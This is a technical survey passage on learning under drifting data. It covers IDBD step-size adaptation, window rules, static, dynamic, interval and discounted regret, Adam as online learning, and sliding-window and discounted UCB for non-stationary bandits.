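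How quickly the step size adapts depends on the meta-step size, η. With η = 0.0156, the step size reached the right region quickly but kept fluctuating between 3.2 and 7.4. With η = 0.00006, it ended between 4.72 and 4.79. With η = 0.00002, it had reached only about 4 after a million looks. Koop suggests starting with a large meta-step size and then reducing it.

Over the first 2,500 looks, IDBD's loss was no higher than that of a fixed step size with the same starting value. When both started at 16, the fixed agent had nearly twice IDBD's loss, and at 32 it had nearly three times as much. For starting values between 2 and 8, the losses did not differ significantly, so IDBD's main benefit was that the agent didn't have to search for a good step size.

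In Koop's version of the task with fair coin flips, IDBD made no significant difference for starting step sizes between 0.0625 and 0.5, and helped only when the starting step size was much too large or too small. Sutton and colleagues describe IDBD's effect as dramatic in the original Half-Moon World and second-order in the coin version, where the learner converges. A better step size keeps helping in the Half-Moon World because the agent has to adapt again each time it crosses into the other region, while most of the benefit with the coin comes at the start.

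On i.i.d. data, IDBD also lengthens its memory very slowly. For a single mean with noise variance σ², the formulas for the discounted mean imply that the step size eventually falls roughly as 4/(ησ²n). With σ = 1 and η = 0.01, this is 400/n, compared with 1/n for the all-time mean. The variance of the estimate is then about 200/n, so IDBD needs about 200 times as many observations as the all-time mean to reach the same accuracy.

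### Separate step sizes for separate weights

Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024) compared IDBD with Adam and RMSProp in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*. Like Adam, RMSProp divides gradients by their typical size, but it does not average the gradients themselves. In one task, a linear model had 20 random inputs. The true weights of 15 inputs were always zero. The other five weights were 1 or −1, and every 20 observations one of them changed sign. A good learner should track these five weights while ignoring the other 15 inputs.

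IDBD did as well as a learner that was given the positions of the zero weights. Adam and RMSProp did slightly worse than plain gradient descent with one step size for all weights, and much worse than IDBD. All the inputs had the same variance and contributed to the same prediction error, so the gradients had similar sizes for fixed and changing weights. Adam and RMSProp divide by those sizes, so they gave both groups similar step sizes.

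A second task had a single target that followed a random walk, with observation noise of variance 1. The standard deviation of the target's steps changed every 50,000 observations to a random value between 0 and 3. The Kalman filter formula gives a best step size of 0.62 when this standard deviation is 1 and 0.91 when it is 3. IDBD followed the changes closely, while RMSProp moved its step size in the wrong direction because faster drift causes larger errors, and RMSProp responds to larger gradients with smaller steps. Even for a learner with the best step size, the typical error doubles when the standard deviation rises from 1 to 3, which would make RMSProp halve its steps.

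These are small linear problems, and Degris and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches for neural networks. Others have extended IDBD to more general losses and to learners that build their targets from their own predictions. *Step-size Adaptation for TD(λ)* (Javed, 2021) compares two independent extensions to learners of the second kind, one that updates β using only the current inputs and one that uses a fading record of earlier inputs. *Meta-descent for Online, Continual Prediction* (2019) contrasts this family with methods that speed up learning by estimating the curvature of the loss. Such methods assume a fixed loss, so a drifting target can mislead them.

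### Where adaptive memory fails

The window rules depend on a reasonable estimate of the noise. In the four-window example, the rule would keep all 1,024 flips if every allowance were doubled, and only 64 if every allowance were divided by ten. Estimating the noise from the data helps, but drift distorts the estimate. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the target jumps by 2 halfway through a window, the variance in that window doubles and its main allowance grows by 41%, which makes the jump harder to detect.

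In *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, Mazzetto (2024) uses the data to estimate the noise for a learner that tracks how often each of many outcomes occurs, such as purchases of each product at an online shop. With 1,000 products and 1,000 recent purchases, a general error bound is √(1,000/1,000) = 1, which is useless. If ten products share all the sales equally, the main term of the data-based bound is only 0.1. But this bound need not fall by 29% each time the window doubles, so the earlier proof no longer works. Mazzetto's method therefore compares each new window with several shorter ones and skips windows whose estimated noise is no lower than before.

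Some tasks need a different measure of noise. To build a prediction interval that should contain 90% of outcomes, the learner must estimate a quantile of its past errors. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift*, check what share of the errors in each shorter window lies below the longer window's quantile. Because they compare shares, a few huge errors can't dominate the result, and the method needs no limit on how large the data values can be.

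IDBD has no noise allowance, but the suitable value for its meta-step size depends on the units of the data. The update of β multiplies two quantities measured in those units, so recording lengths in millimetres instead of centimetres makes every update 100 times as large.

Correlated errors can look like drift. For the repeating coin, a window mean has three times the standard deviation it would have with independent flips, so an allowance of 1/√k covers only two thirds of a standard error. The gap of 0.18 between the means of the last 256 and the last 1,024 flips would be 6.6 standard deviations for independent flips of a fair coin, but it is only 2.2 for the repeating coin. Correlation also affects IDBD. If a sensor measures a fixed quantity and the errors in consecutive readings have a correlation of 0.8, the step size that best predicts the next reading is 0.875, which gives an effective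 memory of little more than one reading. IDBD will move its step size towards that value, although the all-time mean is still the better estimate of the quantity.

Recurring conditions are hard for any method that chooses a single recent window. Suppose a coin's chance of heads alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 every 100 flips. With an allowance of 1/√k, the rule of Han and colleagues usually detects nothing, because each phase ends before the gap becomes large enough. Its estimate stays near 0.5, about 0.1 away from the true chance. After 10,000 flips, a learner that knew the schedule and kept a separate average for each of the two chances would typically be off by 0.007. Han and colleagues leave seasonal patterns to future work. IDBD can learn a step size that suits the usual time between changes, but it doesn't store the old values, so it must relearn them after each change.

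Very recent changes are also hard to detect. Suppose a coin's probability of heads jumps from 0.5 to 0.6 after 10,000 flips, and every window mean equals its expected value. With an allowance of 1/√k, the rule of Han and colleagues still keeps the whole record 100 flips after the jump. After 400 flips, it picks a window of about 1,600 flips, three quarters of them from before the jump, and estimates 0.525. The 400 new flips alone would have given an estimate near 0.6, with a typical error of 0.025.

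IDBD also becomes slow to adapt after a long period without drift. After 100,000 i.i.d. observations with σ = 1 and η = 0.01, its step size is about 0.004. If the target then jumps by one standard deviation, successive errors tend to have the same sign and the step size rises, but it less than doubles before the estimate has caught up. IDBD therefore needs many changes to learn how fast a target usually moves.

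## What performance can be guaranteed when the best choice changes?

The methods so far rely on assumptions about the source, such as independent noise or a limit on the drift. Another branch of online learning does without them. Its guarantees hold for every possible sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent has designed to mislead the learner. No learner can promise a small loss on such a sequence, because every choice may turn out badly. The guarantees therefore concern *regret*, the learner's total loss minus that of a stated comparison strategy. (With rewards, regret is the comparison strategy's total reward minus the learner's.)

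In round t the learner makes a choice xₜ and then sees the loss fₜ(x) of every possible choice x. The kinds of regret differ in which strategy they compare the learner with and in how much weight they give each round.

| Kind of regret | Comparison strategy | Rounds that count |
|---|---|---|
| Static | The best fixed choice u | All T rounds, equally |
| Dynamic | A changing sequence u₁, u₂, …, u_T | All T rounds, equally |
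| Interval | The best fixed choice for one stretch of rounds | That stretch only, but the guarantee must hold for every stretch at once |
| Discounted | The best fixed choice under the same weights | All rounds, with weight λᵏ for the round k steps back |

A learner can have low static regret and still make very poor choices. Suppose that over 10,000 rounds, action A starts with a reward of 1 and action B with a reward of 0, and the rewards swap every 1,000 rounds. Choosing the same action every round earns 5,000. The table compares three learners that choose A when there is a tie.

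| The learner chooses | Total reward | Static regret | Dynamic regret | Worst regret in one phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By flipping a fair coin | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 500 |
| The action with the higher all-time mean | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| The action that paid in the last round | 9,991 | −4,991 | 9 | 1 |

The coin flipper has no static regret but earns only half the available reward in every phase. The learner that follows the all-time mean earns nothing in every other phase.

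Copying the last winner works here only because the rewards contain no noise. If A and B instead gave a reward of 1 with fixed probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, independently in each round, a learner that copied the last winner would choose B 16% of the time. Its regret would average 320 after 10,000 rounds and keep growing in proportion to T. The standard method *Hedge* avoids this linear growth by choosing each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its total past reward. *Online Learning with Bounded Recall* (Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2024) gives an upper bound of √((log d)/T) per round on Hedge's static regret, for d actions with rewards between 0 and 1. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 83 in total. But Hedge gives old rewards the same weight as new ones, so it can be as slow as the all-time mean to respond when the best action changes.

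### Following the best recent action

Schneider and Vodrahalli show that using only the last M rounds, a natural remedy, can fail badly even by the standard of static regret. In the simplest version, the learner chooses the action with the higher total reward over those rounds. Their counterexample is a cycle of 3M rounds, shown here for M = 300.

| Rounds | Action that pays 1 | A's lead in the window | Learner's choice | Learner earns | A earns |
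|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–300 | A | Rises from 0 to 300 | A | 300 | 300 |
| 301–450 | B | Falls from 300 to 0 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 451–500 | B | Falls from 0 to −100 | B | 50 | 0 |
| 501–600 | A | Stays at −100 | B | 0 | 100 |
| 601–900 | Neither | Rises to 100, then falls to 0 | B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 350 | 400 |

In every round from 501 to 600, A gives a reward, but each new reward enters the window just as one of A's rewards from rounds 201 to 300 leaves it. The totals don't change, so the learner stays with B. By the end of the cycle the window contains only zeros, and the sequence can repeat.

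For general M, the learner earns 7M/6 per cycle of 3M rounds and A earns 4M/3, a difference of M/6, or 1/18 per round. A longer window does not help, because an opponent can lengthen the cycle to match. Following the all-time mean would have earned the full 400, since A's all-time total never falls behind B's.

The result applies to every *mean-based* learner, one that gives almost no weight to an action whose total reward is clearly lower than another action's. Hedge is mean-based, so running it on the last M rounds fails too.

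### Averaging over restarts

A learner can safely limit its memory by restarting Hedge every M rounds. In each block of M rounds, its regret against any fixed action is at most √((log d)/M) per round. The same bound holds over the whole run, because each block's bound covers the action that is best overall. No learner that uses only the last M rounds can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. However, restarted Hedge performs worse after every restart, even on i.i.d. data.

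Schneider and Vodrahalli smooth out the restarts by averaging over them. In every round, their learner runs one copy of Hedge on the last round, another on the last two rounds, and so on up to the last M rounds, and averages the M recommendations.

The proof groups these copies by the round in which their data begin. The copies whose data begin at round s contribute to the next M decisions, first with one round of data, then with two, and so on. Together these contributions form an ordinary run of Hedge over M rounds, so the usual regret bound applies. Each decision averages M such runs, so the learner's regret per round has the same bound, apart from small effects at the start and end of the record.

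In the cycle above, averaging over restarts earns about 458 even if each copy follows the leader instead of using Hedge. From round 501, the copies with the shortest memories have data only on payments from A and switch to it at once. By round 600, two thirds of the copies recommend A, although B still leads over the full window.

These copies make the learner sensitive to the order of the rewards, and Schneider and Vodrahalli prove that low regret requires this. Suppose a learner uses a fixed rule that depends on which rewards are in its window but not on their order. If a block of M rewards repeats forever, every window contains the same rewards, so the learner's choice never changes. To have low regret on such sequences, it must choose whichever action is rewarded more often in the window. This makes it behave like the leader-follower in the counterexample, so it has high regret there.

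A recent-window mean ignores order in this way, so no fixed rule that uses only each action's mean over the last M rounds can guarantee low regret in the worst case. In simulations with periodically drifting rewards, however, all the short-memory learners outperformed the standard full-memory one, including the learner that fails in the counterexample.

### Combining learners with different memories

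Averaging over restarts still requires choosing M. The usual way to bound regret on every interval is to run several learners that start in different rounds and combine them. *Online Learning with Gradient-Variation Interval Regret* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of this method: base learners that each cover one stretch of rounds, a schedule that sets which are active, and a meta-learner that weights their recommendations.

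The standard schedule uses stretches whose lengths are powers of two, with those of length 2ᵏ running back to back from round 2ᵏ onwards. In round 13, the active stretches are 13 alone, 12–13, 12–15 and 8–15. In round 10,000, only 14 learners are active.

These stretches can also combine to cover any interval. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2015) splits rounds 1 to 30 into 1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–23, 24–27, 28–29 and 30. The lengths double and then halve, so their square roots form two geometric series. If regret on each stretch is at most c times the square root of its length, regret on an interval of length L is at most about 7c√L.

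The meta-learner gives each base learner a score of 1 when it starts. After each round, it multiplies the score by 1 + ηg, where g is the base learner's reward minus the combined reward. For a stretch of length L, η is 1/√L or 1/2, whichever is smaller. The meta-learner weights the active learners in proportion to η × score. Under these weights the average of g is zero, so the multiplications leave the sum of the scores unchanged. The sum rises only when new learners start, and fewer than 2T of them start in T rounds. No score can therefore exceed 2T. Taking logarithms, and using log(1 + x) ≥ x − x² for x between −1/2 and 1/2, gives

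sum of g over the stretch ≤ √L × (1 + log 2T)

for stretches of at least four rounds. The combination therefore keeps up with a learner that started when the current phase did, without knowing when that was. The bound is loose, though. With T = 10,000, it allows a loss of 349 on a stretch of 1,024 rounds. Later methods replace log T with its square root.

An older kind of guarantee limited regret on every interval to order √T, which for 10,000 rounds is uninformative on intervals shorter than about 100 rounds. The bound by Xie and colleagues depends on how much the slopes of the loss functions change from round to round, so it can be much smaller than √L when those slopes change little. In the alternating example, they are constant within each phase. All these methods need to see how the rejected actions would have performed. According to *Online Learning with Limited Information in the Sliding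 Window Model* (Braverman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), nearly linear interval regret is unavoidable with one observation per round but avoidable with two.

### Targets that move gradually

If the best choice changes abruptly, low interval regret leads to low dynamic regret. With K phases of equal length, regret of order √(T/K) in each phase adds up to order √(KT). For the alternating example, this is about 316, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with 5,000 for the coin flipper.

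If the comparison sequence moves gradually, its *path length* P, the total distance it travels, replaces the number of phases. The best possible guarantee for general convex losses is of order √(T(1 + P)). Deriving a guarantee from interval regret by cutting the record into blocks of length L, and comparing the learner with a fixed choice in each, gives a weaker result when P is smaller than T. The blocks contribute regret of order T/√L, and ignoring the comparison sequence's movement within them adds up to order LP. Balancing the two gives T^(2/3)P^(1/3), which is larger than √(TP).

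Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret*, prove that a better argument cannot fully close this gap. They construct a sequence of decisions whose interval regret is of the best possible order on every interval, but whose dynamic regret is at least of order P^(2/5)T^(3/5). Ignoring constants, for a million rounds and a path length of 100, the best possible dynamic regret is 10,000, the construction's is at least 25,000, and the block argument's upper bound is 46,000. The decisions are a mathematical construction, so a particular algorithm may still do well on both measures.

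Whether low interval regret implies low dynamic regret depends on the shape of the set of choices. It does for probabilities over a finite list of actions, but the counterexample uses a ball. A construction in *From Switching to Dynamic Regret* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain the difference. It replaces the moving comparison sequence with a random one that equals it on average, is typically ε away from it and jumps about P/ε times. For example, a mixture of 70% A and 30% B is the average of a random choice that picks A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. But a point on the edge of a ball is not an average of other points in the ball. Both papers avoid this problem by running the learner on a larger ball and converting its decisions back to the original one.

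For squared loss, each jump adds only a logarithmic amount of regret. The random sequence's deviations cancel on average, apart from a term of order ε² per round. The total regret is therefore of order P/ε + Tε², which becomes T^(1/3)P^(2/3) with the best ε. If the target drifts steadily by b per round, P is bT and the regret per round is of order b^(2/3). The best window's squared error under steady drift has the same order, but this guarantee doesn't require independent noise or a known rate of drift.

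### Regret for every discount factor

A learner that cares most about recent rounds can aim for low discounted regret instead. The weights sum to 1/(1 − λ), or 100 for λ = 0.99, which is about half the effective memory of a discounted mean with the same factor. Yang, Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Discounted Online Convex Optimization*, show that gradient descent with a suitable constant step size has discounted regret of at most

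DG√2/√(1 − λ),

where D is the largest distance between two choices and G is the steepest slope of any loss. With D = G = 1 and λ = 0.99, this is 14.1, however long the learner runs.

The right λ is usually unknown, and ordinary reweighting does not solve the problem because learners tuned to different values of λ minimise differently weighted losses, so there is no common score by which the meta-learner can compare them. Yang and colleagues used a specialised method to combine such learners one after another and obtained a bound of order √(log T/(1 − λ)) for a range of λ at once. Whether such a bound could be obtained had been an open question.

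A year later, the same three researchers found a simpler route. In Yang, Yang and Zhang (2026), *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning Achieves Uniform Discounted Regret*, they start from the fact that discounted regret against a fixed choice is a weighted average of regrets over the most recent rounds. For a long record,

discounted regret = sum over L of (1 − λ)λ^(L−1) × (regret over the last L rounds).

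A loss from k rounds ago belongs to every window longer than k, and the weights of those windows sum to λᵏ, the discount on that loss. The average window length is 1/(1 − λ). So if regret over the last L rounds is at most of order √(L log T), discounted regret is at most of order √(log T/(1 − λ)). Learners with good interval regret already had this guarantee for every λ between 0 and 1.

### From discounted to dynamic regret

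Discounted regret compares the learner with a fixed choice, but it can also be used to bound regret against a changing one. The link comes from Ahn, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam optimizer via Online Learning of Updates*. Write Rₜ(u) for the discounted regret against u after t rounds. Each new round multiplies the old regret by λ and adds the latest difference in loss:

Rₜ(u) = λRₜ₋₁(u) + fₜ(xₜ) − fₜ(u).

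Setting u = uₜ, solving for the latest difference and summing over all rounds gives

dynamic regret = (1 − λ) × [R₁(u₁) + … + R_T(u_T)] + λR_T(u_T)
+ λ × [sum of Rₜ(uₜ) − Rₜ(uₜ₊₁) for t from 1 to T − 1].

In the last sum, the learner's own losses cancel, leaving only the rise in discounted past loss when the comparison moves from uₜ to uₜ₊₁. This rise grows as the memory gets longer, while the factor 1 − λ in the first term shrinks. The identity therefore contains the same trade-off between lag and noise as the choice of a window.

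Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Regret via Discounted-to-Dynamic Reduction*, apply the identity before choosing the learner's settings, which keeps both sides of the trade-off visible. For linear regression with d inputs and outcomes no larger than 1, the main terms of their bound are about

(1 − λ)dT/2 + V/(1 − λ),

where V measures how much the comparison's moves raise the average loss on past data. The best discount factor satisfies 1 − λ = √(2V/(dT)). For d = 1, V = 2 and 10,000 rounds, λ is 0.98 and the two terms add up to 200, or 0.02 per round. If V is unknown, the learner can run several values of λ and reweight them. This is easier than for discounted regret, because total undiscounted loss is a fair score for all of them. *Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting* (2024) had already reached the same optimal rate with a longer proof.

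The new bound for logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, is of order dB log(BT) + √(dBTP), where B is the allowed size of the comparison's parameters. Some earlier bounds grew exponentially with B, and e^B is about 22,000 for B = 10. Another method has a bound that grows more slowly with T and also has no exponential factor, but it takes on the order of d¹²T¹¹ + T²³ operations per round, compared with about d² here.

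### What the reduction says about Adam

Ahn and colleagues showed that Adam, with its ratio of two discounted means, is an online learning method. In each round, the learner chooses the next change Δ to a parameter, and its loss is the gradient times Δ. A standard method, *follow the regularised leader*, picks the Δ that minimises the discounted sum of past losses plus a penalty of Δ²/(2η). The solution is −η times the discounted sum of past gradients, which becomes Adam's update for a suitable η. The best direction changes as the network's parameters change, so a good training rule needs low dynamic regret. On this view, discounting old gradients helps Adam track a moving target as well as limit noise.

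The first bounds on Adam's discounted regret required β₂ = β₁², where β₁ and β₂ are the discount factors for the gradients and their squares. With the usual β₁ of 0.9, β₂ would have to be 0.81 instead of the usual 0.999. *How to Set β₁, β₂ in Adam* (Nguyen, 2025) extended the bounds to other pairs. Setting β₂ = β₁² gives the best bound if the gradients are fixed in advance, but a larger β₂ can do better if the gradients respond to the learner's updates, as they do in training.

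Xie and colleagues prove that a version of Adam that limits the length of each update converges at the optimal rate if β₂ lies between β₁² and 1 and is not too close to either. Their bound is tightest at β₂ = (1 + β₁²)/2, which exceeds β₁ by only (1 − β₁)²/2. For β₁ = 0.95, this gives β₂ ≈ 0.951. This fits the finding in experiments with language models that setting β₁ and β₂ equal often works best. But the guarantee applies only when β₁ is extremely close to 1. To bring the gradient down to a tenth of its assumed limit, 1 − β₁ must be at most about 0.0000024, an effective memory of more than 800,000 updates. The theorem is therefore a better guide to how β₁ and β₂ should relate than to their practical values.

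### Regret that no learner can avoid

A learner can have high dynamic regret even when it predicts as well as possible. This can happen when the comparison uses the best choice for each round separately, because those choices can fit the noise. For example, the best strategy for predicting fair coin flips under squared loss is to predict 0.5 every time, which gives a loss of 0.25 per flip. The best choice for each round is the outcome of that flip, which gives zero loss, so the learner's regret is 0.25 per round.

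In *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*, Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023) object to comparing the learner with someone who knows each round's hidden probabilities but not its outcomes, as many papers do. Those probabilities may not be a feature of the data at all. Suppose two actions have success rates that are drawn anew each round, independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The higher rate averages 2/3, so someone who knows the rates earns 2/3 per round on average. But each action's outcomes are i.i.d. fair coin flips, so past results don't help predict the next round. Every learner therefore earns 1/2 per round on average and has dynamic regret of 1/6 per round.

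The same outcomes can also be described with both success rates fixed at 1/2. Under that description nothing changes and dynamic regret is zero. Whether the problem is called non-stationary and how large the regret is therefore depend on a choice of description that data cannot settle. In an example that Liu and colleagues use, one action succeeds with probability 0.8 and the other's success rate is 0 or 1 at random in every round. Choosing with knowledge of each round's rates yields an average of 0.9 per round, while the best possible learner averages 0.8. If the other action's rate instead persists for long periods, the informed choice still averages 0.9, but a good learner can come close to it. A regret of 0.1 per round would then be a sign of poor learning.

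The objection is weaker against guarantees that depend on path length than against using dynamic regret itself as a measure of skill. When the rates are drawn afresh each round, the better action changes in about half of all rounds, so P is proportional to T. A bound of order √(T(1 + P)) then grows in proportion to T and therefore gives no useful guarantee.

Liu and colleagues propose defining stationarity by the outcomes alone. A problem is stationary if, for any list of actions, the joint distribution of rewards does not depend on which distinct rounds the learner takes them in. This is stricter than the usual meaning in time-series theory, as *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (2022) notes for a closely related definition. The repeating coin is stationary in the usual sense but not in this one, because neighbouring flips are more likely to match than distant ones.

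A learner can also be compared with a strategy that chooses the action with the highest expected reward given all past rewards. With freshly drawn rates, this strategy earns 1/2 per round, so a learner that also earns 1/2 has no regret. However, calculating the expected reward requires a probability model of the source, which the guarantees for arbitrary sequences do not need.

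## What changes when the learner sees only the outcomes it chooses?

Hedge sees what every action would have earned in each round, so it can compare them all. A website that shows a visitor one advertisement has no record of whether another would have drawn a click. This is an example of a *bandit problem*, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", in which the learner chooses one of K options each round and sees only that option's reward. The learner must sometimes choose an option that looks worse, because it can't otherwise find out that its estimate of that option is wrong.

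Suppose first that the odds are fixed. Option A succeeds with probability 0.9 and option B with probability 0.8, independently in each round, so every choice of B costs 0.1 in expected reward. Two standard methods handle this well. *UCB*, short for upper confidence bound, gives each option the index

mean reward so far + √(2 log t / N),

where t is the round and N the number of times the learner has tried the option, and chooses the highest index. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. After a million rounds, UCB has tried B about 2,500 times. B's index is then 0.8 + 0.105 and A's is 0.9 + 0.005, so the two are level.

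In *Thompson sampling*, the learner keeps a probability distribution for each option's success rate. After S successes in N tries, this is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + N − S, which narrows as N grows. In each round, the learner draws one value from each option's distribution and picks the option with the highest draw. It tries B only about 300 times in a million rounds.

The total regret of both methods grows only as log t. After a million rounds it is about 250 for UCB and 30 for Thompson sampling, so the all-time average reward is very close to 0.9 for both.

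### The worst recent stretch

*The Sliding Regret in Stochastic Bandits* (Boone, 2023) examines how bad a recent stretch can be when the all-time average is this good. The *sliding regret* is the largest regret over T consecutive rounds that keeps recurring no matter how long the learner runs. For UCB it is T times the gap, the highest possible value. For Thompson sampling it is just the gap, the lowest possible because any learner with low regret on every such problem must keep trying B occasionally.

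The difference comes from how each method reacts to a lucky draw. When UCB returns to B after trying it N times, a success raises B's mean by 0.2/N, while the extra try lowers its bonus by about 0.05/N. B's index therefore rises by about 0.15/N after a success and falls by about 0.85/N after a failure. A's index hardly moves, because A has already been tried nearly a million times, so UCB stays with B as long as more than about 85% of the tries in that visit succeed.

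Under this random-walk approximation, about a fifth of visits last more than ten rounds and about one in a hundred lasts more than 100. Within a 100-round window, the average visit lasts about nine rounds and adds 0.9 to the regret, compared with 0.1 for Thompson sampling. In Boone's simulations with these success rates, UCB's average regret approached the predicted value.

With Thompson sampling, one success hardly changes the belief about B, so the chance of choosing B in round t falls roughly as 1/t, even just after B was chosen. These chances sum to infinity, so the learner never stops choosing B altogether. But the chance of choosing B twice within T rounds falls roughly as 1/t², which has a finite sum, so such pairs eventually stop.

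UCB keeps making long visits to B forever, but they become so rare that they barely affect the all-time average. They may not show up in the recent average reward either, because a visit lasts only while B is doing unusually well. Regret, by contrast, depends on the chosen options' chances of success, whatever the outcomes. In Boone's example of a drug trial, UCB would give several patients in a row the drug that has done worse so far.

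### When a neglected option improves

Suppose that after a million rounds B starts to succeed every time. UCB returns to B within tens of thousands of rounds and then stays, because every success raises B's index. Thompson sampling at first tries B only about once in 44,000 rounds. Each success multiplies the chance of another try by about 0.9/0.8, so by the same kind of approximation Thompson sampling needs about 400,000 rounds to switch. UCB's sensitivity to lucky draws, which causes its bad stretches, helps it here.

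A learner that keeps an all-time mean for each option may be slow to notice a change even if it explores regularly. Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, study a learner that picks at random in a fixed share of rounds and otherwise takes the option with the highest mean. Suppose that share is 10% and there are two options, A, which always gives a reward of 0.5, and B, which gives 0. After 1,000 rounds the learner has seen about 50 zeros from B. If B then starts giving 1 every time, its mean reaches 0.5 only after 50 more observations, which takes about another 1,000 rounds. Exploring twice as often doesn't shorten the delay, because the learner will also have collected twice as many zeros. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that for every exploration rate, there is a problem with a single change on which this learner has regret of at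 least T/8 over T rounds.

UCB can fail as badly. Suppose two options give no reward for 1,200 rounds, after which A gives 1 and B gives 0.18 per round. Their indices are equal when the rewards change, so UCB picks B first with probability one half. If it does, the reward of 0.18 raises B's index more than the extra try lowers it, and UCB keeps choosing B for the remaining 8,800 rounds of a 10,000-round run, getting 0.82 less each round than A would give.

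### Forgetting brings exploration back

Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analyse two versions of UCB that forget. *Discounted UCB*, which Kocsis and Szepesvári had proposed in 2006, gives a reward from k rounds ago the weight γᵏ. For rewards between 0 and 1, the index of an option is

discounted mean + 2√(ξ log n / N),

where N is now the sum of the weights of the rounds in which the learner chose that option, n is the sum of N over all options, and ξ is a constant. *Sliding-window UCB* uses only the last τ rounds. Its index is

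window mean + √(ξ log min(t, τ) / N),

where N counts the option's tries within the window.

Both versions measure an outcome's age in rounds, including those in which the learner chose another option. The count of an ignored option therefore shrinks even when its mean stays the same, and the learner treats the estimate as less certain. With discounting at γ = 0.9975, an option ignored for 1,000 rounds keeps only 8% of its count, and its bonus grows 3.5-fold. In ordinary UCB, the bonus of an option ignored between rounds 10,000 and 11,000 grows by half a percent. With a sliding window, an option whose outcomes have all left the window has a count of zero and an infinite bonus, so the learner must try it again.

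This renewed exploration never tapers off. With three options that succeed with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, a window of 1,214 rounds and ξ = 1/2, the learner spends about 12% of its rounds on the middle option and 4% on the worst. This lowers its average success rate by about 0.02 compared with always choosing the best option.

The bounds show the same trade-off. If the success rates change Υ times in T rounds, sliding-window UCB chooses a given inferior option at most on the order of

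T log τ / (τ × gap²) + τΥ

times, apart from a smaller term. The first part is the price of relearning and the second the price of outdated data. With the best τ, which is proportional to √(T log T / Υ), the regret is of order √(ΥT log T). Discounted UCB achieves √(ΥT) log T. Both tunings require T and Υ in advance.

### Garivier and Moulines's simulations

The first simulation ran for 10,000 rounds with three options. Option 1 succeeded with probability 0.5 throughout and option 2 with probability 0.3. Option 3 started at 0.4, rose to 0.9 at round 3,000 and fell back to 0.4 at round 5,000. Discounted UCB used γ = 0.9975, which gives an effective memory of 799 rounds. The window was 1,214 rounds long.

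Ordinary UCB reacted very fast to the rise, because it had tried option 3 only about 200 times and the bonus was still large. It reacted very slowly to the fall. By round 5,000, option 3 had an all-time mean of about 0.85. At a success rate of 0.4, it would take more than 6,000 further tries for option 3's index to fall to option 1's, and only 5,000 rounds were left. In the sliding window, option 3's mean falls to 0.5 after roughly 1,000 rounds.

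Discounted UCB did almost as well as the sliding window, and both wasted much less time than ordinary UCB or EXP3.S, a randomised method designed for arbitrary reward sequences. In the second simulation, one option stayed at 0.5 while the other moved smoothly between 0.1 and 0.9. The two forgetting methods followed the cycles with nearly equal regret, but ordinary UCB failed to identify the better option.

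Later evidence is less favorable to discounting. *An Empirical Comparison of Forgetting Mechanisms for UCB-based Algorithms* (Chen, 2025) found in simulations built from film ratings and online recommendation data that a well-configured sliding window was robust, while the regret of discounted UCB grew linearly. One possible cause is discounted UCB's larger bonus. With ten options, γ = 0.99, ξ = 1/2 and a best option that leads all others by 0.2, discounted UCB chooses the best option only about 15% of the time, compared with 29% for a sliding window with the same effective memory.

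### The price of watching for changes

Garivier and Moulines also prove a limit for every learner. They compare a problem with fixed odds to a modified version in which an inferior option becomes the best for one stretch of rounds. Over a wide range of cases, the product of the learner's regrets on the two problems is at least a constant times T, so at least one of the regrets must be of order √T or more. UCB's regret on the fixed problem is only of order log T, so its regret on some modified version must be at least of order T/log T.

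A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the learner tries the inferior option once every m rounds and needs 20 tries to recognise an improvement. Over a million rounds, it loses 1,000,000/m times the gap between the two options. If the inferior option then improves enough to lead by the same gap, the learner loses another 20m times the gap before it notices. The two losses are equal when m = √(1,000,000/20), or about 224, and each is then about 4,500 times the gap.

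Sliding-window UCB can't always reach the √T rate, even with a perfectly chosen window. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that for every window there is a problem with at most one change on which its regret is at least

(1/20) × (K log T)^(1/3) × T^(2/3),

or T/20 if that is smaller. With a short window, the learner keeps losing the data it needs to tell two nearly equal options apart. A long window can lock it onto the wrong option after a change, as in the example of ordinary UCB. This doesn't contradict the earlier bound, which assumes a fixed gap, whereas the new proof adjusts the gap to the window.

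EXP3.S has a guarantee of order √(KT log(KT)) on the same problems, so the weakness comes from the sliding window rather than the task. Because of the constants, however, with two options the window's lower bound exceeds the EXP3.S guarantee only after more than a trillion rounds.

### Options described by features

A learner choosing among thousands of advertisements on a website can't learn about each one separately. In a *generalised linear bandit*, each option has a list of d features x, and its expected reward is a known increasing function of x·θ, where the weights θ are unknown and may drift. Most earlier methods refit θ to stored observations in every round, so the time and memory they need grow with the length of the full record or the recent window they keep.

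*Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (Lee and Oh, 2026) presents an algorithm that needs only the latest observation, the current estimate of θ and a d × d matrix H. The matrix is a discounted sum of the curvature of past losses, plus a small constant term that is not discounted. Each update minimises a quadratic approximation of the latest loss plus a penalty for moving θ, and H makes this penalty larger in directions that recent choices have covered well. The exploration bonus is β√(xᵀH⁻¹x), where β controls its size. If the learner stops choosing options with a certain feature, the curvature in that direction fades and the bonus grows again, as in discounted UCB.

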